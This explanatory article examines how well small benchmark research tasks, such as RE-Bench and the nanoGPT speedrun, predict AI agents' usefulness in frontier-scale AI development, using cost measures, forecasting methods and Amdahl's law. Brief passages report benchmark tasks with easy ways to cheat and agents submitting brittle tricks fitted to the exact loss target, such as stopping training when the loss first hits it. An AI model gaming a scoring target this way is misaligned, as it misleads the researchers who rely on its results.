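# The gap between small-scale research tasks and frontier-scale AI development work

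## What frontier AI development involves and what research benchmarks test

Frontier AI development is the work of producing the strongest current AI models, from choosing research directions to training a model and delivering it to users. Only a handful of companies do it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. AI agents now do part of the work. These are language models that act over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a code editor and a program that launches experiments. Testers mostly measure how good agents are at AI research by giving them benchmark research tasks, which are self-contained research or engineering problems with a fixed budget of time and computing power, scored by a program or against a marking scheme.

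Forecasters rely on benchmark results. If AI could do all of AI research, each better model would help build the next, and progress might become very fast. However, a typical test takes a day or less on one to eight chips, and the agent works alone on a modest amount of code. Frontier AI companies train their models on thousands of chips at a time, with many teams working in codebases that can run to millions of lines. Researchers disagree about transfer, the degree to which success on benchmark tasks carries over to frontier AI development, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing roughly how a frontier model is developed.

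### From chips to a finished model

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that determine the text it produces for a given input. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the output. Nearly all of the arithmetic is multiplication and addition on large grids of numbers, so developers use AI chips, which carry out huge numbers of these operations at once. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally developed for computer game graphics, and Nvidia's H100 is a common one. A node is one server, usually with eight chips. A cluster is many nodes connected by a fast network so that they can work on a single job. The largest models do not fit on one chip, and one chip would be far too slow anyway, so engineers split the data, the weights or the layers of the model among many chips, which is called distributed training.

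In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. The resulting model can continue almost any text but is a poor assistant. In the later stages, called post-training, developers train it to follow instructions and finish tasks. One of the main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference means running a model to produce output. It happens whenever a user sends a request, and also during reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate attempts before the grader can score them. A developer therefore has to keep training software and inference software working together.

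A large training run uses a sizeable share of a company's chips for weeks or months, so a company can try only a few and does smaller experiments first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about the company's use of agents, describes the steps in making an improvement. Researchers devise it, write evaluations to judge the model's performance, write software to try the idea at scale, watch the training for bugs and unsafe behaviour, and finally build the change into a core training run. A failure at any step can delay the rest.

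### Six phases and more than sixty tasks

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives a much finer breakdown in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). It is modelled on O\*NET, a US database that describes about 1,000 occupations by their tasks and skills, and which economists use to estimate how automation will affect jobs. O\*NET itself is too coarse to break down AI R&D. The nearest occupation, computer and information research scientist, has 15 tasks, and nearly everything an AI engineer does would fit the first, which is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software".

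Epoch AI therefore drew up its own list of more than sixty tasks in six phases, using earlier literature and brainstorming. It split a task in two if AI might plausibly automate the parts at very different times. The group considered sorting the work by training stage instead (pretraining, post-training and inference), but writing experiment code would then have appeared under every stage. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), an older source, provides further examples for most of the phases. Owen interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work.

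The first phase, decide, covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. A typical decision is whether to scale up a particular post-training recipe. Owen found that this high-level planning took up relatively little of the interviewees' time but was crucial to how productive a project was. The second phase, design, produces research ideas and engineering specifications, such as a plan for an experiment or an adaptation of someone else's idea to a new system.

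The third phase, Build, produces code and datasets. Some of the code is experiment code, such as a quick trial of a change to a model's architecture. Some is infrastructure code, the software that trains, serves and tests models and on which the experiments depend. Owen's interviewees also distinguished writing prototypes from performance engineering, which means making an established system use less compute or memory, or preparing it to run at large scale. This phase also includes debugging, which involves reproducing an error, finding its cause and changing the code.

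The fourth phase, run, is where the size of a frontier company shows most. It might start from a finished benchmark with the software around it, and end with a set of results. Epoch AI divides the phase into three parts:

- Monitoring runs. People watch training, reinforcement learning and evaluation jobs while they are under way, notice trouble early and bring the job back to health. Owen's interviewees spoke of checking logs, detecting faults in the cluster and resolving errors. The work is often repetitive and takes a lot of time, yet it may demand high reliability.
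- Hardware operations. The aim is to keep big clusters in working order, fully used and quick to recover after a fault. Close to this is what Owen calls organising distributed training: allocating chips to jobs, writing the scripts that submit and track those jobs, and investigating problems in the network or the hardware.
- Inference reliability. The service behind a product such as a chatbot has to stay up, stay fast and come back soon after a failure.

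For most kinds of work, the interviewees could either suggest a test for AI agents or comment on an existing one. None proposed a concrete test for organising distributed training, although two of the eight stressed how much it mattered. Owen wrote in 2024 that this work is vital at large compute budgets but less well documented in benchmarks and research publications. It remains the part of frontier AI development that outsiders have the fewest ways to observe.

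The fifth phase, analyse, covers experiments, trained models, deployed products and other people's research. A researcher might check whether results support a hypothesis, read individual examples, or fit a scaling law, a curve that predicts a model's loss (its prediction error) from its size, data or training compute. The last phase, communicate, covers findings, feedback, status and decisions. One of its tasks is writing memos that summarise the lessons of a piece of work. Epoch AI suggests that agents might never need to write such memos if they can share information in other ways, in which case the task would disappear without anyone automating it.

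Each task on the list has a rating from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 1, it is occasionally useful for looking something up or polishing text. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person leads the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large pieces of the task under close direction. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. At 5, it does the whole task with little or no human involvement.

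The ratings are the judgement of the people who wrote the list, and Epoch AI calls them "quite subjective". Adding them up would not show how far away full automation is, because nobody knows which tasks AI would have to take over before progress sped up sharply. The list also covers only how people do AI research now, and future systems might make progress in entirely different ways. But it describes current work specifically enough that OpenAI has used it to classify what its own agents do.

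### RE-Bench and its successors

Benchmark research tasks have a simpler structure. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares seven models on 36 tasks from the AutoLab collection, each with the same five parts: an objective, starting code that works but is deliberately poor, an expert's reference solution, a time limit and a program that checks the result. The agent has to improve the starting code before time runs out. Fifteen tasks involve optimising software systems, ten are puzzles, seven involve developing models, and four require code in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips.

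The best-known collection of this kind is RE-Bench, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published in November 2024. It has seven environments, each consisting of a problem and the machine and files for working on it. In one, the agent receives a script that fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model a little further) and must make it run faster without changing what it does. In another, it must write a fast GPU program for a single mathematical operation. In a third, METR has scrambled part of a model, and the agent must restore as much of the lost performance as it can. In a fourth, the closest to a frontier company's problem, the agent must choose the settings for a training run from the results of much smaller runs. The other three tasks are to build a text model without certain basic operations such as division, to turn the old, small model GPT-2 into a usable chatbot,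 and to write prompts and surrounding software that let GPT-3.5 solve programming problems in Rust. No environment needs more than one node of eight H100s.

The raw results are not comparable with each other, since one is a running time and another a share of problems solved. METR rescales them so that the supplied starting solution scores 0 and its own reference solution scores 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{starting result}}{\text{reference result} - \text{starting result}}$$

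For several environments, the formula uses the logarithm of the result. A score above 1 means that the agent or person has beaten the reference.

To measure human performance, METR recruited 61 experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. They scored above zero in 82% of the attempts and matched or beat the reference solution in 24%. The agents of the time ran on models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. With two hours in total per environment, the best agent scored about four times as high as the experts, but the experts made better use of extra time. They were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the best agent with 32 hours, which could consist of several shorter attempts, of which only the best counted.

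Later models have closed that gap. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page, which draws on run logs released by METR, counts every run as a pass or a fail. The newer 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 9% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62% and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 97%. Later models do not always score higher, as GPT-5 passed 38% and the later GPT-5.3-Codex passed 25%. Because the benchmark has only seven environments, these figures are better evidence of the overall rise than of the ranking of models with similar scores.

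Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports average scores of 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro and 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on METR's original scale, both above the human reference. In the environment with the fine-tuning script, Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the script's running time from 300 seconds to 47, compared with 94 for the reference solution. Despite its average of 1.04, Gemini 3 Pro has a pass rate of only 35% in the METR logs. Both figures can be right, because a few very high scores can lift an average above 1 despite several failures, and the two organisations may have run the model with different software and time limits.

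Google DeepMind also judged that the average of 1.27 was below its alert threshold for machine learning research, which it sets lower than the level of capability it regards as critical. So in early 2026 a model beat expert reference solutions on small tasks, on average, but its developer did not conclude that it was close to accelerating or automating AI development to a dangerous degree.

The top pass rate on RE-Bench is 97%, which leaves little room to separate the strongest models. Newer benchmarks are more varied but don't use more hardware. *1GC-7RC* (Kampa, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) gave agents seven tasks in fields from language to molecular graphs, each on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, with a limit of 40 to 120 minutes. The training data for the language task is about a million characters of Shakespeare. The agent may not use the internet, install software or leave its own directory,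 and it cannot alter the scoring script. The tasks in *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) are longer, but the agent again has a single chip, an Nvidia H20, for 24 hours. It either reproduces a published paper from scratch (PaperBench) or works on a machine learning competition (MLE-Bench Lite).

Tasks like these fall under the design, build and analyse phases of the six-phase list, and each covers only part of that work. Somebody else has already decided what is worth doing. The agent has no colleagues to persuade or inform, and it runs an experiment by starting a job on one machine and reading the output. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small GPT-2 model, which could be a RE-Bench task, with coordinating five projects at once in a million lines of code, with no clear criterion for success.

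### A millionth of a large run

The difference in computing power is easy to work out. An H100 can in theory perform about 10¹⁵ operations (single multiplications or additions) a second at the precision common in training. Real training jobs get perhaps 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Eight chips for eight hours, the upper limit for a RE-Bench attempt, therefore give

$$8 \text{ chips} \times 28{,}800 \text{ seconds} \times 4 \times 10^{14} \text{ operations per second} \approx 9 \times 10^{19} \text{ operations,}$$

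or roughly 10²⁰. A round figure for a very large training run is 10²⁶ operations, which is also the size above which California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts a model as a frontier model. The benchmark attempt comes to about a millionth of that. One node would need almost a thousand years to complete such a run. To finish it in 90 days, a company would need about 32,000 H100s, or 4,000 nodes. The tasks in 1GC-7RC are smaller still: two hours on one A100 amounts to about 10¹⁸ operations, a hundredth of the RE-Bench budget.

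Not every frontier model takes 10²⁶ operations to train, and for a run of 10²⁵ the fraction would be one in a hundred thousand. The comparison is also only with the large run itself. Researchers do many smaller experiments to prepare for it, and the smallest of those may be close in size to a benchmark research task.

Some of the work exists only because of the scale. Suppose a chip fails once in five years on average. A node with eight chips would lose one about every seven and a half months, so an agent with an eight-hour task would almost never have to deal with a failure. A cluster of 32,000 chips would lose 17 or 18 a day, and somebody would have to keep the run going despite these failures. Mistakes also waste more compute at this scale. An agent that ruins a RE-Bench attempt wastes at most 64 chip-hours and can start again from the supplied code. Losing a day on 32,000 chips wastes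 768,000 chip-hours, equal to 12,000 such attempts.

Computing power is only one of the ways in which the two kinds of work differ:

| | Benchmark research task | Frontier AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One node at most; often a single chip | Clusters of thousands of chips |
| Code size | Often a few files that the agent can read in full | Up to millions of lines, shared by many teams |
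| Length | 40 minutes to 24 hours | Weeks or months for one large run, with many experiments before it |
| Feedback | A fixed measure of success, often available within minutes | Partial and slow; often no single measure of success |
| Number of people | One agent, or one expert for comparison | Many teams, for research, infrastructure, hardware and serving |
| Cost of a mistake | At most 64 chip-hours in RE-Bench, and a fresh start | Up to hundreds of thousands of chip-hours a day, and few chances to repeat the run |

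## The view that small tasks are a good guide

Some researchers and forecasters expect skill on benchmark research tasks to mostly carry over to frontier AI development. They think the difference in computing power matters less than it seems to, because an agent that is good at small experiments could take over many of those that lead up to a large run. METR expects some frontier research to be cheap to check, such as efficiency gains in post-training and inference, and small trial runs are a cheap substitute for pretraining. However, a company may not see the real effect of a new pretraining method until it has spent millions of dollars on training.

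### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun, an open contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, provides the best public record of what small experiments can achieve. Entrants have one node of eight H100s and must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages. At that loss, predicting the next fragment of text is about as uncertain as picking from 27 equally likely options. The contest began with the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. The hardware and target stay fixed, but entrants may change the architecture, the training settings and the low-level GPU code. Each record is a new version of the code that beats the previous best time, so improvements accumulate.

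In April 2026 METR published an analysis of the first 77 records, which 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. The records cut training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A METR researcher, with help from the coding agent Claude Code, classified each record by the depth of the idea and by its origin. Techniques taken straight from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work 3.0 times, and new inventions 1.6 times, which multiply to roughly the total. Deeper ideas accounted for a speedup of only about 1.5 times, compared with about 21 times for shallow and moderate changes together. Record 12, for example, gained 30% mainly by moving to a newly released library.

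If most of the progress came from modest changes, agents could contribute a great deal without deep insight. However, a frontier company probably already uses most of the published techniques that gave the speedrun its easy early gains. The later records are therefore a better comparison, and a third of those set after January 2025 came from inventions, compared with only one of the first 20.

### How Muon reached frontier-scale models

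The one invention among the first 20 records is also the best example of an idea that travelled from a small task to very large models. Record 3 introduced Muon, an optimizer, which is the rule that turns the gradient (the direction in which the weights should move to reduce the loss) into an actual change of the weights. Muon works on a whole grid of weights $W$ at a time. It keeps a running average of recent gradients, $M$, which mathematicians can always factor into two rotations, $U$ and $V^{\top}$, and a list of strengths, $\Sigma$. Muon leaves out the strengths:

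$$M = U \Sigma V^{\top}, \qquad W \leftarrow W - \eta\, U V^{\top}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The update is therefore as large in directions where the gradient is weak as in directions where it is strong. Exact factoring at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates $UV^{\top}$ with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, which AI chips do very fast.

As METR notes, GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, two large Chinese models, later used Muon. Kimi K2 has about a trillion weights, some 8,000 times as many as the speedrun model. But its developer, Moonshot AI, had to add a safeguard against unstable training to use Muon at that scale.

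The people who found these ideas did not need much hardware. METR interviewed two prolific contributors, who had each used about $3,000 to $4,000 worth of GPU time across all their records. One of them said, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." The two said that contributors commonly experiment on a single chip and move to a full node only for final tests.

Muon is strong evidence that a small task can produce an idea that matters at the frontier. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens, because METR's analysis does not show how many of the other 76 records would help a large model. METR cautions that training 124 million weights probably differs substantially from training 100 billion or more, and that tricks which work only at small scale are unlikely to transfer. Because people invented Muon, its success is also little evidence of whether agents could have invented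 it.

### What agents have contributed

Four of the 77 records, all from late 2025 or early 2026, list an AI agent alongside a human contributor. Hiverge improved the distributed training and some of the connections between layers. Locus merged steps of the loss calculation into one GPU program, and Aster changed how GPU code reads memory. Station adjusted the learning-rate schedule and started training on short sequences. It also found that compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months. All four agents are specialised systems that companies built for research and optimisation.

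METR rated the four contributions as shallow to moderate, and none as an invention. But a random sample of recent human records would look much the same, and four cases are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Outsiders also do not know how much the humans directed the agents, how much compute the agents used or how many attempts failed, since only successes enter the record. Contamination is also possible, because a model may have seen the relevant ideas in its training data and be remembering a solution rather than finding one. Starting an agent from the latest record prevents it from copying later entries, but it may still know the idea from the research literature.

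### The expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR proposed a way to compare agents with people that takes account of cost. Let $A(x)$ be the improvement that an agent achieves with $x$ dollars, including the cost of its experiments, and $H(x)$ the improvement that people achieve with the same budget. The expenditure horizon is the budget $E$ at which the two are equal:

$$A(E) = H(E)$$

Below this budget, the agent is the better buy, but above it people are, because agents tend to make quick gains and then level off. If agents stopped levelling off sooner than people, the curves would no longer cross and the measure would be undefined. METR points out that if this happened across all frontier AI research, many definitions of automated AI research would be met.

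METR tried the measure on the speedrun. Its two interviewees estimated that six of their records had taken 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster in total. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind each submission, and settled on about 16 hours of work per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then started six models from record 78, with 32 H100s and up to $10,000 each.

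GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found nothing that survived re-testing, so their horizon was zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 had the highest, with a lasting speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with a speedup of about 1%. METR estimated that all the human work on the speedrun cost about $250,000, and concluded that agents working alone had so far had little effect on its progress.

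The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two leading models' ideas, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The best was GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that feeds data to the chips. Others were brittle tricks fitted to the exact loss target, such as stopping training at the first check where the loss happened to reach it, and would be useless to anyone training a different model.

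METR also found direct evidence of contamination. In earlier runs from record 12, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named a technique from a later record. METR left those runs out of its results. None of the models showed knowledge of records after number 78.

The dollar figures depend heavily on how much a 1% improvement is assumed to cost people. If it cost $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120, and at $10,000 it would rise to $14,400. The modest results are still awkward for the view that small tasks are a good guide, because the speedrun is a small, well-measured problem of the kind that should suit agents. The difference between older and newer models fits that view better. The tests left out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which had all come out by the time The Decoder published *METR introduces a new metric*.

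### Scores that rise together

The speedrun covers only pretraining, and METR leaves open how faster progress there would combine with the rest of AI research. Supporters of transfer also argue more broadly that models tend to improve at many things at once. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which is informative only if a model that does well on one test usually does well on others. Forecasters use it to estimate results on tests that a model has not taken. If a common factor explains all these scores, it should also raise abilities that frontier companies need but nobody measures.

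Most benchmarks have answers that a program can check, which weakens the argument. Their scores could all rise together while skills that are harder to check, such as choosing a research direction, lagged behind. METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), covers both kinds of task.

This view relies mainly on the time horizon, which is the estimated time a person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January she had predicted a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human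 Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. In one, they designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, but the staff found none of them useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model "clearly below the bar". Judgement seems to improve along with other skills, but from a much lower level, and METR has too few of these tasks to say how quickly.

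### Why measurement is getting harder

METR's update also reports that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure, partly because few tasks remain that models cannot do. Cotra explains that METR's older test suite was nearly saturated by March, and that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. The essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars.

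For most tasks in the new suite, METR estimated the human time instead of measuring it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much errors in these estimates matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person's time and another's would raise or lower a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the speed of progress is more certain than the length of the horizon.

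Even a precise time horizon can be hard to interpret. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

A separate problem for studies of real work is that many developers now run several agents on different tasks at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes, as METR explained in its *February 2026 progress report*.

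### Benchmarks plus gaps

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, has proposed a method he calls "benchmarks + gaps", which uses benchmarks without treating them as the whole job. It is meant to predict when AI will speed up algorithmic progress to about five times the rate it would have without any AI from after 2024. Lifland thinks this would require nearly full automation of research engineering and the ability to choose experiments at least as well as a typical researcher at a frontier company.

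The forecast starts from the date when agents saturate RE-Bench. Lifland gave this about even odds of happening by the end of 2025, and he was close, since it happened early in 2026. The next step is to list the most important things that the benchmark leaves out:

- Longer tasks. METR's time horizon follows progress on this gap most directly.
- Poorer feedback. An agent in RE-Bench can score its work as it goes. METR's judgement tasks are an early attempt to measure performance without such a score.
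- Large codebases. RE-Bench has nothing comparable to a company's shared code.
- Cost and speed. Agents would have to be much cheaper or faster than people. The expenditure horizon measures the cost side, so far on a single problem.

Lifland also allows for gaps that nobody has thought of. He estimates how long each would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress, and then adjusts for growth in compute and for the help that AI itself gives. In simplified form, the date $T$ is

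$$T = T_{\text{saturation}} + \frac{g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_n}{p}$$

where each $g$ is the time for one gap at the 2024 pace and $p$ is the average pace afterwards, with 2024 as 1. Lifland found it plausible that AI would reach the fivefold speedup by the end of 2028. Saturation in early 2026 leaves nearly three years for that. A recent estimate of the pace comes from METR's study of Anthropic, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises: capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because of AI. If that pace held, gaps worth almost six years at the 2024 pace would close in time.

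The method usefully lets a critic dispute one gap at a time. But estimates of the gaps' sizes rest largely on judgement, and Lifland regards them as the most important and most uncertain part. The method also depends on progress being fairly continuous. Lifland has granted that forecasters would learn little from it if a large speedup required a new paradigm that benchmark trends could not predict, on the scale of the shift to language models. He doubts that a large speedup would require one, and expects experiments that need few resources to make new paradigms more frequent too.

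### What would count against the view

Forecasters could correct for a constant gap between benchmark results and real work, so such a gap would not be enough to refute the view. A growing gap would be more damaging, and there is some evidence of one. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used internal data from OpenAI and Google on the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports the results as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as high, respectively. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. Four months at one company is a short record, and staff may have given agents harder work as the models improved. If the gap kept widening on a fixed set of real tasks, it would be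 hard to argue that benchmark skill largely transfers.

Judgement tasks could provide similar evidence if scores on them stalled while scores on checkable tasks kept rising. A more direct test would be to apply the changes that agents found in the speedrun to a model a hundred times larger. If human inventions such as Muon still helped at that size and the agents' changes did not, success on the small task would be a poor guide to what agents can contribute at the frontier.

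## The view that untested work sets the pace

Some researchers accept the benchmark results but doubt that they imply much about frontier AI development. They argue that benchmark builders can only use certain kinds of task, which tend to be the ones that suit AI best. They also argue that when a process has many necessary steps, the slow ones determine how long it takes. If both claims are right, agents could reach perfect benchmark scores while AI development became only a few times faster.

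### How tasks get into benchmarks

A benchmark builder needs tasks that are cheap to run, that a program or marking scheme can score, and that a newcomer can do from written instructions. Much of the work at a frontier company is different. For example, there is no answer key for choosing which training recipe to scale up, and the choice depends on what colleagues have already tried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that goals are often ambiguous and feedback slow.

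METR's original time-horizon paper illustrates the selection. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used 170 tasks, all scored automatically. They acknowledge that such tasks usually need much less context than a task in the middle of a larger project. None involves working with other agents, and very few punish a single mistake. In January 2026 METR raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also changed or removed some tasks, mostly because they had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). These changes were sensible, but unclear instructions and unreliable measures of success are common in real projects, so removing them also makes the tests less realistic.

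Training may also improve models fastest at the kind of work that benchmarks contain. The philosopher Toby Ord points out in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the result.

Task length is no longer the main obstacle for AI agents. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, an agent has to recreate a program without seeing its source code. It has the documentation and can run the original without limit to compare outputs. Agents can now complete tasks in this benchmark that would take people weeks, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). Tom Adamczewski, who develops the benchmark at Epoch AI, attributes this partly to the precise specification, which lets an agent track its progress. The work that benchmarks miss is therefore better described as vaguely specified than as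 long.

Adamczewski also suspects that the complexity of long, real-world tasks is inherently hard to capture in a benchmark. In 2020 he would have expected an AI that could answer expert-level science questions to affect the economy much more than such systems later did. His colleague Greg Burnham thinks people expected too much. In his view, a good score shows that a model can do similar tasks, and anything beyond that is extrapolation. But he adds that coding agents have proved useful on many tasks that don't obviously resemble the published benchmarks.

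### Amdahl's law

Untested work would matter little if it took up almost none of the time. Amdahl's law, a formula from 1967 about computers with many processors, shows how much difference its share makes. Suppose that a project takes time $T$, that a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times faster, and that the rest does not change. The new time is

$$T_{\text{new}} = (1-p)\,T + \frac{p}{s}\,T$$

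and the speedup of the whole project is

$$S = \frac{T}{T_{\text{new}}} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + \dfrac{p}{s}}$$

If 75% of the work becomes ten times faster, the whole becomes $1/(0.25 + 0.075) \approx 3.1$ times faster. The unchanged quarter then takes up 77% of the remaining time, so speeding up the rest further achieves little. Making that part 100 times faster instead of ten raises the overall speedup only to 3.9. Even if it took no time, the overall speedup would be $1/(1-0.75) = 4$.

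The fivefold speedup in Lifland's forecast would therefore be impossible if more than 20% of the work stayed at its old speed. If agents did the rest ten times faster, the unchanged share would have to be about 11% or less.

In April 2025 Steve Newman, who chairs the Golden Gate Institute for AI, used this reasoning against the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI eventually speeds up research as much as 2,000-fold. In the discussion under *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, he imagined 200 activities that each make up at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is far better than people at 150 of them and moderately better at 40, but little help with the last ten, those ten still make up at least 1% of the work, so progress can be at most 100 times faster. That limit rules out the scenario's most extreme speedups but easily allows a fivefold one. The limit would be higher if AI did the last ten activities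 much faster than people, even if no better.

Amdahl's formula may overstate how much agents speed up work, because it counts all the time saved on the fast part. Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, considers a case where AI can do task A quickly but cannot do task B, and B requires knowing how A was done. A person who delegates A then has to work out how it was done, and may do better to do both tasks themselves. Becker thinks this helps explain the gap between benchmark results and the results of a METR trial in early 2025, in which experienced developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. The tools in that trial are long out of date, but a better model avoids this problem only if it can also do B or can explain its work on A well enough for the person to do B.

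### When people reorganise the work

Amdahl's law assumes that each kind of work makes up a fixed share of the total and that more of one kind cannot make up for less of another. Either assumption may fail in a company. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies the formula to chip design, cautions that real workflows are not serial and that the share of work being accelerated changes when agents also help with specification, debugging or checking.

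People can also do more of the work that has become faster. This is the idea behind Gustafson's law, a 1988 reply to Amdahl. In the example above, a company that kept the same working hours and divided them the same way could do $0.25 + 0.75 \times 10 = 7.75$ times as much work. It might run ten times as many experiments for each decision about what to scale. But the tenth experiment is probably worth less than the first. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) describes the gain as "exploitation scaling, not exploration scaling", since it comes from more routine work rather than more new ideas.

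Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. At $\sigma = 0$, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. A result in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the maximum speedup when AI can do a share $p$ of research tasks with unlimited computing power and people do the rest. For $\sigma$ below 1, it is

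$$S_{\max} = (1-p)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

With $p = 0.75$ and $\sigma = 0$, the limit is 4, as in Amdahl's law. It rises to 6.3 at $\sigma = 0.25$ and 16 at $\sigma = 0.5$, and grows without bound as $\sigma$ approaches 1. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026) puts the elasticity between AI-written code and human review at 0.25, so more code is of little use without more review. This figure is only a rough guide, because research tasks at a frontier company may be easier or harder to substitute for one another.

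The share of the work that AI can do is also growing. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by Anthropic's own account, AI did 1% of the company's research and development in March 2026 and 26% in August, with people supervising only from a high level. If nothing else became faster, a share of 26% would limit the speedup to about 1.35 times. That limit rises as the share grows, so one calculated from the March figure would have been far too low by August.

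Newman withdrew part of his objection after Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explained how to read AI 2027's milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" in the scenario has to beat people even at the research task it finds hardest, so by definition no human-only research remains to slow it down. The disagreement then becomes how long it would take to build such a broadly capable system. In *Updates from comments on AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman says his view now depends largely on how fast AI improves at messy tasks that are hard to verify, and on what the full range of work in AI development looks like. Epoch AI's list of more than sixty tasks has since helped with the second question.

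Lifland replied that coding projects lasting months also contain many vague steps with no clear measure of success, so an AI that could do them would have learned to handle vagueness, and its other skills should not be far behind. MirrorCode complicates this argument because it shows that some very long coding tasks are precise from start to finish.

### The 16 messiness factors

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much messiness matters. They took the tasks in RE-Bench and in HCAST, a METR collection of software tasks that take people between a minute and 30 hours, and gave each one point for every factor present:

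| Source of the mess | Factors |
|---|---|
| Goal and scoring | Scoring is not purely automatic; the scoring rules are partly hidden; the agent has no ready-made way to check its answer; the solution must serve the task's purpose as well as its wording |
| Mistakes and resources | A limited resource can run out; the starting state is hard to restore; an irreversible mistake is fairly likely |
| Surroundings | The environment changes by itself; causes are hard to tell apart; opponents exploit weaknesses; the work needs real-time coordination |
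| Nature of the problem | It comes from real life; it is novel; the agent must seek out information; the agent must modify itself or its tools; the agent must improve its own general abilities |

Several of these are typical of large training runs. The paper's example of causes that are hard to tell apart is an agent optimising a distributed computing system that has occasional cascading failures. The agent may not be able to tell whether a failure was caused by its own changes, a shift in load or chance.

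The average task scored 3.2 out of 16, and none scored above 8. The paper estimates that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. For HCAST tasks, each extra point was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than expected from the task's length. If that trend held for a research paper scoring 12, the success rate would be about 70 percentage points lower than for an average task of the same length, but this extends the trend well beyond the data.

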